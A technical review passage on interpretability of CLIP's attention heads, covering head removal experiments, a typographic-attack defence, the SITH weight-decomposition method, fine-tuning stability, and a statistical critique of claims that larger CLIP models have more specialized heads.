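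*Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) first ran the single-head removals mentioned earlier on a Chinese-language CLIP. The five heads whose removal helped retrieval most were all in the last three layers, where TextSpan finds many of its clear labels. Removing all the individually harmful heads together raised average recall from 81.1% to 82.6% on images not used to select the heads.

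The researchers then searched for the best combination of heads, either with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates candidate selections, or by training one adjustable setting per head. Good combinations typically contained 30% to 40% of the heads. For English-language CLIP models, the genetic algorithm raised ImageNet accuracy from 68.12% to 69.17% in the base model, from 72.62% to 74.11% in the large model and from 76.17% to 77.28% in the huge model.

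The method weakens a head rather than removing it entirely. It divides the head's attention to the image patches by ten, then rescales the weights to sum to 1 again, which shifts attention to the class token. Stronger suppression worked less well, so the harmful heads may still have carried something useful.

Whether a head is harmful also depends on the task. The researchers used ordinary photographs with captions to choose which heads to remove. Removing the heads selected by the genetic search raised accuracy in finding the right image from 74.8% to 77.4% on other natural images, but lowered it from 27.7% to 20.3% on images of computer code. Some heads that reduce accuracy when CLIP matches photographs with captions may be ones it needs to recognize code. If so, a labelled head can be specialized and still reduce accuracy on some tasks, so improved accuracy after its removal is not evidence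 that the label is wrong.

For the same reason, an improvement after removing labelled heads is weak evidence for the label unless removing random heads brings no improvement. If a third of the heads can slightly hurt performance on a task, part of the ten-point gain from removing random heads on Waterbirds seems less surprising.

### Heads that read text in images

CLIP can mistake a picture of a cat for a goose if somebody adds the word "Goose" to it, which researchers call a typographic attack. These attacks are a good test of specialization because the experimenter can use the same photograph with and without the word. A head that specializes in text should affect the classification only when the word is there.

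In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (July 2026), Liu, Ye and colleagues looked for such heads without TextSpan or any list of sentences. They sampled random directions in each head's internal space and checked whether the head drew the information corresponding to each direction from the patches containing the added word.

Suppose that a head gives patch j the attention weight A_j, and that the patch's information has the value V_j along a sampled direction. The head's output along that direction is the weighted average F = Σ_j A_j·V_j. The effect of paying slightly more attention to patch j is then

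A_j · (V_j − F)

A patch's value is the derivative of F with respect to the score from which the head computes the patch's attention weight. It equals that weight times (V − F), where V is how much of the direction the patch carries and F is the attention-weighted average of V. The value is high only if the head already attends to the patch and the patch carries more of the direction than average. For example, a head might give half of its attention to a patch with text, where V is 2, and a quarter to each of two patches where V is 0. F is then 1, so the text patch gets 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 and the others get −0.25 each. A head that repeatedly produces this pattern on images with added words may specialize in text.

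Sampling random directions can work within a head because its internal space is small and one good direction is enough. If each direction has a 1% chance of showing a clear pattern, about 300 samples give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The same search in the full residual stream would need far more samples, because the stream has many more dimensions and mixes the output of all the heads.

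For classification, Liu and colleagues then made the class token in the selected heads attend only to itself, so that it received nothing from the image patches. They took this step from an earlier defence called Dyslexify. Many models that answer questions about images use the patch vectors and have no class token to adjust, so for these they replaced the heads' whole output with zeros. They report that the interventions made both kinds of model more robust to misleading words, and that the classification intervention outperformed earlier defences, including trained ones.

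They aim to find the smallest set of components whose removal keeps errors low on both attacked and clean images. The clean-image requirement corresponds to the condition that removal should spare other tasks. It matters because the intervention blocks everything the class token would have received from the patches through those heads. If a text-reading head also carried a lot of information about animals, removing it should lower accuracy on ordinary photographs of animals.

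An obvious comparison with TextSpan would be to check whether this method also selects L22.H8, the letters head of ViT-L/14. It probably should, but the two methods look for slightly different things. The head's descriptions concern the shapes of single characters, whereas a typographic attack works through the meaning of a word. The November 2026 paper on typographic circuits assumes that the visual and lexical parts of such a feature come from different heads. If so, L22.H8 might supply only the visual part, and removing it alone might not stop the attack.

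The label may also hold only for the class token. Basile and colleagues compared what each late head adds to the class token with what it adds to the image patches, and the two were least similar for L22.H8. On the patches, the head's largest component had a mixture of descriptions, including a natural landscape, the Egyptian pyramids and italic text, and letter descriptions appeared only in the second-largest. Zeroing this head in a model that relies on the patch vectors could therefore remove more than information about letters.

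### Choosing heads by a score

In the tests on Waterbirds and Country-211, the choice of heads depended on a person or a language model reading short lists of descriptions and naming what they had in common. *Head Pursuit* (2025), from the same team as *ResiDual*, instead uses the scores described earlier, which measure how much of a head's variance the words for one property explain. Every head gets a score, including those whose top five descriptions look mixed.

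Such scores would make a stricter removal test possible. Researchers could rank the late heads of ViT-L/14 for place, remove them one at a time from the top, and check whether removing higher-scoring heads reduces the background's influence on Waterbirds more than removing lower-scoring ones. They could repeat the test with the ranking for colour, which should make much less difference. The half of the background's influence that remained after the 2023 removal might come from heads with middling scores for place. *Head Pursuit* tested the scores in models that generate text, not in CLIP's image encoder. CLIP would need a different set of word vectors because its image encoder doesn't produce words.

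## What the weights show: several concepts within one head

TextSpan labels a head based on its output for a set of images, so gaps in those images can distort the labels. Gentile and colleagues avoid this problem with SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), which they published in March 2026 and used for their Waterbirds rerun. SITH identifies a head's role from its weights and describes that role in more detail than TextSpan does. For example, in a head that TextSpan labels as a colour head, SITH finds separate directions for red, purple and other colours.

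### From a weight matrix to a set of directions

SITH sets aside the attention weights, which depend on the image, and analyses only the value-output matrix W_VO. It forms this matrix by multiplying the head's value and output matrices, after absorbing the learned scale of the preceding layer normalization. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard factorization, then breaks the matrix into simple parts. For a patch vector z,

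W_VO·z = Σ_j σ_j · ⟨u_j, z⟩ · v_j

Each u_j is a reading direction, and ⟨u_j, z⟩ measures how strongly the patch's vector z points along it. The head multiplies that amount by the singular value σ_j and writes the result along the direction v_j. If σ_j is 3 and the inner product is 0.5, the head writes 1.5 times v_j, before the attention weight scales it down. The reading directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the writing directions. The parts are ordered by σ_j, largest first.

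SVD is closely related to the principal component analysis described earlier. If the patch vectors varied equally in every direction, a head's writing directions would be the principal components of its output. Real patch vectors vary more in some directions than in others, so the two methods can rank a head's directions quite differently.

Gentile and colleagues then map each writing direction into the shared space by applying the final layer normalization and the matrix P. To correct for the gap between images and text in that space, they subtract the average image vector from the direction and the average text vector from every concept, then rescale the results to length 1. The average image vector comes from CC12M, a collection of captioned web images, so their description of SITH as "data-free" isn't strictly accurate. But they subtract the same average for every head, so it could hardly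 explain why one head is matched with colours and another with places.

### How COMP picks the concepts

The simplest way to describe a direction is to list the concepts closest to it. This works poorly for a direction that stands for a red apple if the pool contains only "red" and "apple", because the single closest concept gives half of the meaning. SITH therefore uses COMP (Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit), which builds the direction from a few concepts with non-negative weights. In each round, COMP gives every remaining concept γ the score

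score(γ) = ⟨r, γ⟩ + λ · (average of ⟨γ, s⟩ over the concepts s already chosen)

where r is the part of the direction that the chosen concepts don't yet cover. COMP adds the concept with the highest score, recomputes all the weights by least squares without letting any fall below zero, and updates r. The second term is absent in the first round.

λ controls the tradeoff between closeness of fit and coherence. With λ = 0, COMP is ordinary non-negative matching pursuit. Suppose COMP has already chosen "pink red". "Telephone" has an inner product of 0.20 with the remainder and 0.1 with "pink red". For "scarlet", these values are 0.10 and 0.6. Ordinary matching pursuit would choose "telephone". With λ = 0.3, the value used for the published examples, "telephone" scores 0.23 and "scarlet" scores 0.28, so COMP chooses "scarlet".

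This makes the lists easier to read, but it also hides some of what SITH is meant to find. If a direction combined two unrelated concepts, the second term would push COMP towards choosing five variants of one of them. A list of similar concepts is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a single meaning.

### Directions for red, winter, pairs and the Californian coast

Gentile and colleagues used five concepts from ConceptNet for each direction. The table lists four directions from the LAION-2B version of ViT-L/14. The last column, explained below, is calculated from the published weights.

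| Head and direction | TextSpan label | Some of the five concepts | Highest possible cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| L23.H8, strongest | Colour | "pink red", "scarlet reds", "red background" | 0.91 |
| L22.H7, strongest | Seasons | "late december", "winterwear", "barren trees in winter" | 0.84 |
| L20.H4, strongest | Number | "two girls", "comedy duos", "two credit cards" | 0.94 |
| L21.H11, fourth | Place | "surf culture", "catalina island", "southern california" | 0.49 |

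All four fit the TextSpan labels and are more specific. The counting head L20.H4 has a direction for pairs, which also fits the earlier nearest-neighbour example, where this head matched images with two objects.

For six heads of this model, Gentile and colleagues printed the five strongest directions, with a short title for each. The middle column gives results from the earlier tally of the 64 TextSpan lists.

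| Head | TextSpan list | Titles of the five strongest writing directions |
|---|---|---|
| L22.H2 | Place, clear | outdoor locations; event rooms; shops; road and automobile; travelling areas |
| L22.H3 | Objects, clear | fabric items; shirt and table; dress; body parts; miscellaneous objects |
| L23.H0 | Pattern, leaning | wax and similar; leather; leather; steel and drink; paper |
| L23.H4 | People, clear | men; couples; spouse; group; girl |
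| L23.H8 | Colour, clear | red; purple; blue; orange; yellow-blue |
| L23.H11 | Mixed | the letters M; P; ISO; S; D |

The theme shared by the directions in each row is better evidence of specialization than any one list of concepts. COMP favours coherent lists, but it describes each direction separately, so this can't be why five directions of the same head all concern colours.

The agreement between the methods also removes two doubts about TextSpan. SITH runs no images through the head, so ImageNet can't have produced the roles they agree on. The ChatGPT pool, with its extra sentences about colours and letters, can't have produced them either, because SITH's concepts came from ConceptNet. The methods still share CLIP's text encoder and the matrix P, so any distortion there would affect both. Gentile and colleagues say the methods agree for many heads, but they give no count and chose which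 heads to print. Running SITH on all 64 heads and comparing the labels blind would show how far the agreement extends.

The weights also help with two of the conflicting labels noted earlier. None of the five strongest directions of L22.H3 concerns a place, so "objects" is probably the right label for that head. SITH finds concepts related to people in L23.H4, not in L23.H11.

L23.H11 is the most interesting disagreement, because its TextSpan list has no common theme, while its five strongest directions all have letters as titles. The 2023 pool has plenty of sentences about letters, so a lack of them can't be the reason. Perhaps the head can respond strongly to letters but rarely does so on ImageNet, where few photographs contain much writing. The CC12M images that match these directions do contain those letters, often in watermarks. But the concepts behind the titles are strings such as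 "mcos", "msfc" and "mvcs", and ConceptNet has so many abbreviations that some might match almost any unusual direction. A good test would be to compare the head's output on the same photographs with and without added text.

Splitting a head into directions doesn't guarantee one concept per direction either. "Steel and drink" and "shirt and table" look like mixtures. SVD requires perpendicular directions, but the text vectors for different colours probably aren't perpendicular, so the directions can't all line up with colour words. If two singular values are nearly equal, their directions could be rotated within their plane and still fit the matrix almost equally well. "Red" and "purple" might then be one of many ways to divide a plane of colours.

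### How well the concepts fit

Gentile and colleagues compared three ways of choosing concepts, with 5, 10, 20 or 50 concepts per direction. They measured fidelity, the cosine similarity between a direction and its reconstruction, and coherence, which the language model GPT-5-mini rated from 1 to 5.

| Method | Fidelity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest concepts | Poor, and hardly better with more concepts | High |
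| Plain non-negative matching pursuit | Highest | Low, even with five concepts |
| COMP | Close to plain matching pursuit | Much higher than plain matching pursuit |

COMP had the best balance of fidelity and coherence in each of the last four layers. Its higher coherence is almost guaranteed because its score favors concepts that resemble each other, but the small loss of fidelity is a useful result.

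The judge was also rather lenient. Its instructions were to look for indirect as well as direct relationships, and a list of the colour red, a poppy, an apple and a Ferrari got full marks in one of the model answers. This shouldn't affect the ranking of the three methods much, but it makes the absolute scores hard to interpret.

None of the methods reconstructs every direction well. Even with 50 concepts, the cosines averaged over the four layers stay below about 0.7, which leaves about half or more of a typical direction's squared length undescribed. Gentile and colleagues suspect that some directions carry information with no human-readable meaning.

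With five concepts the fit can be much looser. All the vectors have length 1 and COMP sets its weights by least squares, so in the shared space the cosine between a direction and its reconstruction can't exceed the sum of the weights (last column of the first table). The sum is 0.49 for the Californian direction, so the five concepts account for at most a quarter of its squared length. For the direction titled "the letter M", the sum is 0.38 and the limit is 15%. A combination of five well-chosen vectors from 1.35 million random ones would reach a cosine of about 0.39 with any target in 768 dimensions. The fit alone therefore doesn't support the label "the letter M". The evidence for it is the letters in the head's other directions and the images.

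Fidelity and coherence improve towards the last layer. This matches the tally of TextSpan lists, where clear labels were rare in layer 20 and common in the last two layers. Gentile and colleagues suggest that earlier layers hold simpler features, for which ConceptNet has few words, and that P suits the last layer best.

### Accuracy and matching images

To test whether the part the concepts leave out matters, they replaced all the writing directions in layer 23 with their reconstructions and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and on datasets of cars, flowers and pets. The loss was negligible, so the missing part seems to matter little for telling these classes apart. But the edit kept layer 23's reading directions and singular values and didn't change the other late layers, so CLIP could still use plenty of unaltered information.

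Another test used images from CC12M. For each direction, the researchers retrieved the images whose class token at that layer pointed in the most similar direction, and asked the language model to rate from 0 to 2 how well four of them matched the concepts. SITH scored consistently high in the last four layers and highest in the last. TextSpan scored lower with both its own pool and ConceptNet, so the larger pool doesn't explain SITH's advantage.

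This supports the labels for the directions, with some reservations. The judge's instructions allowed symbolic and metaphorical connections and told it to "be imaginative", and two matching images out of four were enough for the top score. Scores for mismatched lists would show how much of the result is due to leniency. The comparison also tends to favour narrow labels, because images retrieved for a single direction should match "red" better than a list of several colours. Finally, the class token at layer 23 contains what every earlier component has written, so a set of red images shows that the direction represents red in CLIP's residual stream, but not that L23.H8 wrote that information.

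Editing the weights tests the labels more directly. In the Waterbirds experiment described earlier, removing the directions related to place worked slightly better than removing whole place heads. For three other classification tasks, Gentile and colleagues strengthened directions whose concepts resembled the task's class names and weakened the rest, changing each by at most 20%. Accuracy rose slightly, from 76.5% to 77.5% on flowers, from 36.6% to 36.9% on aircraft and from 50.1% to 50.9% on textures. Random rescaling lowered it slightly on all three.

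An attempt to suppress unsafe content was less successful. GPT-5-mini picked out directions related to violence, sexual content and similar categories, and the researchers removed or reversed them. Given an unsafe image, the model then retrieved the matching safe text among its top ten results in 40.4% of cases, up from 38.9%. Given an unsafe text, it retrieved the matching safe image in 29.5% of cases, up from 29.3%. Safe-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained for this purpose, reaches 62.3% and 46.3% on these two tasks. Either the labels miss most of the relevant directions or much of the unsafe content reaches the output by other routes, such as the MLP blocks.

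### What the weights leave out

A singular value measures how strongly a head would respond to an input, not how often that input occurs. Adding up the patches with their attention weights α_i gives the head contribution in terms of the same directions:

c_head = Σ_j σ_j · a_j · P·v_j, where a_j = Σ_i α_i·⟨u_j, z_i⟩

The image affects the head's output only through a_j. Suppose a "red" direction has a singular value of 3 but its a_j varies by only 0.1 from image to image, while a "wood" direction has a singular value of 1 and its a_j varies by 2. The head's output then varies by 0.3 along the red direction and by 2 along the wood direction. SITH would rank red first, while TextSpan, given equally good sentences for both, would rank wood first. TextSpan's order is more relevant to what a head does on real images, but SITH can reveal what the head could do on untested images.

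Signs are a problem here, as they are for TextSpan. Reversing the signs of u_j and v_j together leaves the matrix unchanged, so the end of the axis that COMP describes is arbitrary. COMP could equally have labelled the "red" direction with whatever lies opposite red.

The reading directions also have labels, which pair oddly with those of the writing directions. In L23.H8, "yellow" goes with "blue" and "orange" with "purple". In L23.H4, "women" goes with "men", and in L22.H2, "house rooms" goes with "outdoor locations". Each pair shares a theme, which is further evidence that the heads specialize. But taken literally, the labels imply that a patch pointing towards yellow would make the head write blue. The head might be correcting or sharpening what the residual stream already contains. The labels for reading directions may also be less reliable, since P was trained on the final class token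 and the reading directions act on an earlier stage. Gentile and colleagues found that concepts reconstruct the reading directions slightly less well.

### Stability under fine-tuning

People often fine-tune CLIP (train it further on a particular task), so it matters whether fine-tuning changes a head's directions. Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned the value and output matrices in the last four layers of ViT-L/14 for ten epochs on flowers, pets or birds. They used both ordinary training and LoRA, which takes less compute and restricts the change in each matrix to a few directions. They then compared each head's writing directions before and after, using the similarity measure from *ResiDual Transformer Alignment* and weighting the directions by their singular values.

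The directions remained very similar under both methods and on all three datasets, but the similarity measure depends mostly on the strongest directions. If a head had two directions with singular values of 3 and 1, and fine-tuning completely replaced the weaker one, the similarity would still be √(81/82), or about 0.994. High scores therefore mean that the main directions changed little, but fine-tuning could still have added new, weaker ones.

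The researchers also applied SVD and COMP to the matrix after fine-tuning minus the matrix before. GPT-5-mini judged most of the resulting directions relevant to the new task. Training on flowers gave "alpine flowers", training on pets gave "english bulldog" and "egyptian mau", and training on birds gave "black catbird". They conclude from this that fine-tuning mainly reweights existing directions instead of learning new features. The evidence for stability is good, but the reweighting claim needs more support, because a weak new direction for bulldogs would produce the same results. Measuring how much of the change lies along the head's original directions could test this claim.

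The result may not hold for other models or kinds of task. In *From Behavior to Geometry*, Wang, He and Ling (2026) found that LoRA learned new directions in the middle layers of a language model that had to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words. These directions were concentrated at the words that mattered for the task. Gentile and colleagues changed only the last four layers, and their tasks used photographs of subjects that probably appeared often in CLIP's original training, so the tasks may have required few new directions.

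## Comparing model sizes and training datasets

Most of the evidence so far comes from one model, the LAION-2B version of ViT-L/14. In September 2024, *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* extended the labelling to six models, and in 2025 *Pruning the Paradox* scored the same six again with a new measure. Avinash Madasu of Intel Labs is the first author of both papers. Both conclude that larger CLIP models are more interpretable, meaning that more of their heads specialize in a single property. The published scores support this claim only weakly, because many of the gaps between models are small enough to be due to chance and the two papers rank the models differently.

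### Three measures

Both papers start from the first five TextSpan descriptions of each head in the last four layers. The researchers labelled five heads by hand, gave these to ChatGPT as examples, and had it name the common property of each remaining head.

The entanglement score measures how often, on average, heads have the same label. The paper gives no formula, but the score is probably the proportion of heads whose label also belongs to another head, because multiplying each published score by the model's number of late heads gives almost exactly a whole number (0.359 × 64 ≈ 23, for example). The researchers treat a low score as good because a property is then easier to tie to one head.

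This score seems a poor guide to specialization. The five clear colour heads of ViT-L/14 would all count as entangled. A model full of incoherent heads would get the best possible score, zero, if ChatGPT gave each head a different odd label. The score also depends on ChatGPT's choice of words, because a head labelled "Landscapes" doesn't count as sharing a property with one labelled "Locations".

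The association score is the share of heads for which at least three of the five descriptions match the label. The researchers judged the matches by hand.

The Concept Consistency Score (CCS), also used in the removal experiments, is the number of a head's five descriptions that match its label. A description counts only if three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet) all accept it. As a check, one of the researchers judged 100 descriptions from three CLIP models. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.81 and 0.83. This is good evidence that the language models can tell whether a description fits a label, but it doesn't test whether the label is useful.

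Because all three judges must agree, a head can also easily miss the top score by accident. Suppose each judge accepts a truly matching sentence 95% of the time, independently of the others. All three then accept it 86% of the time, and a head with five matching sentences gets a CCS of 5 only 46% of the time. Real judges probably make mistakes on the same sentences, so such a head should miss the top score less often than this.

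### The published scores

The 2024 paper gives these results:

| Model | Training data | Entanglement | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 0.437 | 0.437 |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp | 0.520 | 0.145 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 0.500 | 0.354 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 0.541 | 0.166 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 0.359 | 0.453 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 0.343 | 0.562 |

Both large models have lower entanglement and higher association than all four base models. This is the best evidence for the claim about size. If size made no difference, the two large models would still take the top two places on a given measure once in 15 times, and the two measures aren't independent because they use the same labels. (The paper's text also states that OpenAI's large model is more entangled than its smaller ones. The scores show the opposite.)

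The 2025 paper reports the share of heads at each CCS. Converted to numbers of heads, the results are:

| Model and training data | CCS 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Share with 5 | Share with 3 or more | Average CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 1 | 3 | 8 | 13 | 15 | 8 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 3.3 |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 5 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 3.0 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 1 | 3 | 6 | 14 | 14 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 3.4 |
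| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 3 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 3.4 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 4 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 3.1 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 1 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 19 | 21 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 3.7 |

Madasu and colleagues emphasize the fraction of heads with a CCS of 5, which is 0.33 in the LAION-2B version of ViT-L/14 and 0.17 in OpenAI's ViT-B/32. They infer that larger models with richer training data are better at learning specific concepts.

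### Could the gaps be chance?

That contrast is between 21 of 64 heads and 8 of 48. A two-proportion test checks whether the gap between the two proportions is larger than expected if every head in both models had the same chance of a top score. The test divides the gap by its standard error to get z, and by convention a z of about 2 or more counts as evidence of a real difference.

| Comparison | Heads with a CCS of 5 | z |
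|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, both OpenAI | 10 of 48, 16 of 64 | 0.5 |
| ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, both LAION-2B | 13 of 48, 21 of 64 | 0.7 |
| ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, both OpenAI | 8 of 48, 16 of 64 | 1.1 |
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI, and ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 8 of 48, 21 of 64 | 1.9 |

Only the last comparison comes close to 2. It is the widest of the 15 possible gaps between six models, so it has to meet a higher threshold than a comparison chosen in advance. The two models also differ in size, patch width and training data at once. Between models trained on the same data, the gaps are well within what chance would produce. If every head in all six models had the same 25% chance of a top score, a spread at least as wide as the published one would arise nearly half the time.

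There are too few heads to rule out an effect of size. For the two LAION-2B models, the gap is about 6 percentage points, with a 95% range from roughly −11 to +23, so a real advantage of ten points could easily go unnoticed. The test also favors the claim in one respect, because it treats heads as independent draws even though each model is a single training run and only two of the models are large. Training the same model from several random starting points would show how much the number of consistent heads varies by chance.

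In the association scores, 36 of the 64 heads in the large LAION-2B model reach the threshold, compared with only 8 of 48 in the base model. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (z = 4.2). OpenAI's models differ little, with 29 of 64 heads reaching the threshold in ViT-L/14, 17 of 48 in ViT-B/16 and 21 of 48 in ViT-B/32. The claim about size therefore has clear support from only one pair of models, on one measure.

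### The two papers disagree

In all six models, the share of heads with a CCS of 3 or more is higher than the association score. The values are 0.63 and 0.15 for the DataComp model, and 0.77 and 0.17 for the LAION-2B version of ViT-B/16. The two measures should be similar, since both depend on whether at least three of five descriptions match. If anything, the CCS share should be lower, because it also requires three judges to agree.

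The order of the models changes too. By the CCS share, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 ranks fifth of six, below both of OpenAI's smaller models, and its average CCS is also lower than theirs. It has more heads with the top score than they do, but it also has 11 heads that score 0 or 1, compared with four in each smaller model. Among the LAION-2B models, the large one still leads, but the gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 7, with a z of about 1, so the one clear result for size does not appear in the second paper.

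A likely reason is that the labels changed. The 2024 paper also presents CLIP-InterpreT, an application for exploring single heads. Its examples from OpenAI's ViT-B/16 label L10.H5 an "animals" head and L11.H8 an "environment" head, while the 2025 paper labels them "Subjects" and "Effects". A broader label fits more sentences, so the same five descriptions can fail under the 2024 label and pass under the 2025 one. The human judges in 2024 may also have been stricter than the language models used later.

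The choice of label matters most for heads that have no clear property. Some of them got a CCS of 5 through the vague labels noted earlier ("Descriptive", "Descriptions" and "Visual") or a similar one, "Themes". ChatGPT labelled others "Diverse" or "Varied", which describe the list as a whole rather than any one sentence in it, so those heads scored 0 or 1. Six of the 11 lowest-scoring heads in OpenAI's ViT-L/14 are labelled "Diverse" or "Diversity". If ChatGPT had called them "Descriptive", the model might have had 22 heads with the top score instead of 16. That change would be larger than the gaps that the claim about size depends on.

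Excluding heads with one of the four vague labels from the count of top-scoring heads leaves 6, 11, 8, 8, 15 and 17, in the order of the table. This supports the claim somewhat better, since 25% of the large models' heads now count as top-scoring, compared with 17% of the base models' heads, and the z for the pooled comparison rises from 1.4 to 1.7. That is still below the usual significance threshold, and pooling again mixes patch widths and datasets.

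The published lists also contain small errors. The 2025 paper gives L11.H0, labelled "Locations", as an example of a head with three matching descriptions, but the only head with that number and label in its full lists is in the LAION-2B version of ViT-B/16, and it is listed there with five. Counting one head differently changes a base model's share by two percentage points, about half the gap between OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14.

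### How much of each model the last four layers cover

The most serious problem with comparing sizes may be the choice of layers. The last four layers are a third of a base model but only a sixth of ViT-L/14, and consistent heads become more common towards the end of the network. The four layers therefore start relatively earlier in the base models, which should lower their scores.

The lists of heads with a CCS of 5 make it possible to compare like with like:

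| Model and training data | Last layer | Last sixth of the layers | Last third of the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 4 of 12 (33%) | 5 of 24 (21%) | 8 of 48 (17%) |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 4 of 12 (33%) | 6 of 24 (25%) | 11 of 48 (23%) |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 6 of 12 (50%) | 8 of 24 (33%) | 10 of 48 (21%) |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 6 of 12 (50%) | 8 of 24 (33%) | 13 of 48 (27%) |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 3 of 16 (19%) | 16 of 64 (25%) | Not scored |
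| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 5 of 16 (31%) | 21 of 64 (33%) | Not scored |

The large models have no lead over ViT-B/16 in the last sixth of the layers, and they do worse in the last layer alone. These counts are even smaller than the earlier ones, and the result depends on which layers are included. With the last two layers of every model, the LAION-2B version of ViT-L/14 rises to 44%, above the 33% of both ViT-B/16 models, while OpenAI's is at 28%. It isn't obvious which comparison is fairest, because nobody knows whether specialization depends on a layer's relative depth or its distance from the output. But the apparent advantage of size in the original comparison could come entirely from the four-layer rule.

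Gandelsman and colleagues chose four layers by their direct effect on ImageNet accuracy. To compare models fairly, one could apply that criterion to each model separately and include enough layers to account for, say, 95% of the accuracy that direct effects provide.

The models also differ in patch width, so a head in ViT-B/32 works with much coarser image regions than one in ViT-B/16 or ViT-L/14. OpenAI's two base models differ only in patch width, and the share of heads with a CCS of 5 is 4.2 percentage points higher in ViT-B/16 than in ViT-B/32. It is another 4.2 points higher in ViT-L/14. Neither gap means much by itself, but there is no reason to attribute the second to model size when an equal gap appears between two models of the same size.

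### Training data

The comparison includes an OpenAI and an OpenCLIP version of each architecture, giving three pairs that differ in training data. In every pair, the OpenCLIP version has more heads with a CCS of 5 (11 against 8, 13 against 10, and 21 against 16). The 2025 paper attributes this to larger and more diverse datasets, but each gap has a z-score below 1, and the pooled z-score is only 1.4. On the association scores, however, OpenAI's versions of the base models do much better.

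Another problem with the first pair is that the DataComp model is surprisingly weak. It correctly classifies 42% of the dishes in Food-101, compared with 84% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, it classifies 34% of the images correctly, compared with 69% for OpenAI's model. A model trained at full scale on DataComp-1B should not be this far behind.

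Both papers call the weak model only "datacomp", which could refer to several models. LAION's *OpenCLIP DataComp*, a collection of released models, contains at least three versions of ViT-B/32. DataComp has four scales, whose pools range from 12.8 million to 12.8 billion samples according to LAION's *Announcing DataComp*. Judging by its low accuracy, the weak model is most likely the medium-scale one described in LAION's *Model card for CLIP-ViT-B-32-DataComp.M-s128M-b4K*, but neither paper confirms this. The "s128M" in that model's name stands for 128 million training samples, about a hundredth of the 13 billion used for the extra-large version.

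If it is right, the pair doesn't isolate the effect of the dataset's composition, as the researchers suggest it does, because the models also differ in how much they were trained. It also raises a doubt about CCS, because a model that has learned so little has more heads with the top score than a far better model of the same architecture. Perhaps heads specialize early in training, or perhaps TextSpan lists can look consistent even when the head doesn't represent the property very well.

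The candidate pool may also favour one model, the LAION-2B version of ViT-L/14. Gandelsman and colleagues labelled that model's heads, and they extended the pool after seeing early results, presumably from the same model. The later papers appear to use the same pool, since the garbled "Intrica wood carvingte" is in them too. The LAION-2B model ranks first on every measure. It may be the most specialized of the six, but its results probably also influenced the pool more than any other model's did.

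The labels of the top-scoring heads fit this suspicion. In the LAION-2B version of ViT-L/14, four are "Colors", four are "Locations", and one each is "Letters", "Shapes" and "Patterns". In OpenAI's version, nine of the 16 are "Locations", one is "Colors", and none has any of the other three labels. Training on different images and captions may produce heads that specialize in different properties. But if researchers had built the pool around OpenAI's model, they might have added dozens of sentences for something that its heads represent and the present pool misses. Testing both models with a pool adjusted to neither would separate the two explanations.

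### Redundancy in larger models

Larger models seem to lose less accuracy when their consistent heads are removed. Removing all heads with a CCS of 5 lowered accuracy far more in the two ViT-B/16 models than in the two ViT-L/14 models. Removing just the object heads from a ViT-L/14 lowered its accuracy on object photographs from 92.1% to 91.25%. Madasu and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, with larger models spreading information over more heads so that others can make up for the missing ones.

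Part of the difference arises because the removals took out a larger share of all heads in the ViT-B/16 models (7% and 9%) than in the ViT-L/14 models (4% and 5%). They also removed half of the last layer's heads in both ViT-B/16 models, but only three and five of the 16 in the ViT-L/14 models. These larger shares don't seem to explain the whole difference, because ViT-L/14 has only 2.7 times as many heads, while the loss per removed head was more than four times as large in ViT-B/16 for the LAION-2B versions and more than nine times as large for OpenAI's.

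*Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* provides some independent support. Its genetic search for the best combination of heads suppressed 31% of them in a base model, 34% in a large one and 40% in a huge one. For Chinese-language versions, the figures were 28%, 38% and 40%. The paper takes this as a sign that larger models contain more redundant heads. The figures measure redundancy only loosely, because the search could either keep or suppress a head that makes no difference. However, a model with more such heads would also be consistent with redundancy.

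This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the earlier one. The 2024 interpretation took the large models' low entanglement as evidence that their heads rarely share properties, while the 2025 interpretation attributed the large models' robustness to overlap between heads. Both can be true only if heads with different labels carry much of the same information, in which case the labels poorly describe how functions are divided among the heads. The TextSpan lists already contain some overlap of this kind. For example, the two location heads of ViT-L/14 share three of five descriptions. Removing such heads one at a time and then together would test redundancy directly. If either head can replace the other, removing one should reduce performance only a little, and removing both should reduce it much more.

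### Do different models have the same heads?

Another way to compare models of different sizes and training data is to look for heads that play the same role in each. Matching heads by number doesn't work, because the heads within a layer are interchangeable before training starts. For example, L23.H4 is a people head in the LAION-2B version of ViT-L/14 but is labeled "Objects" in OpenAI's version.

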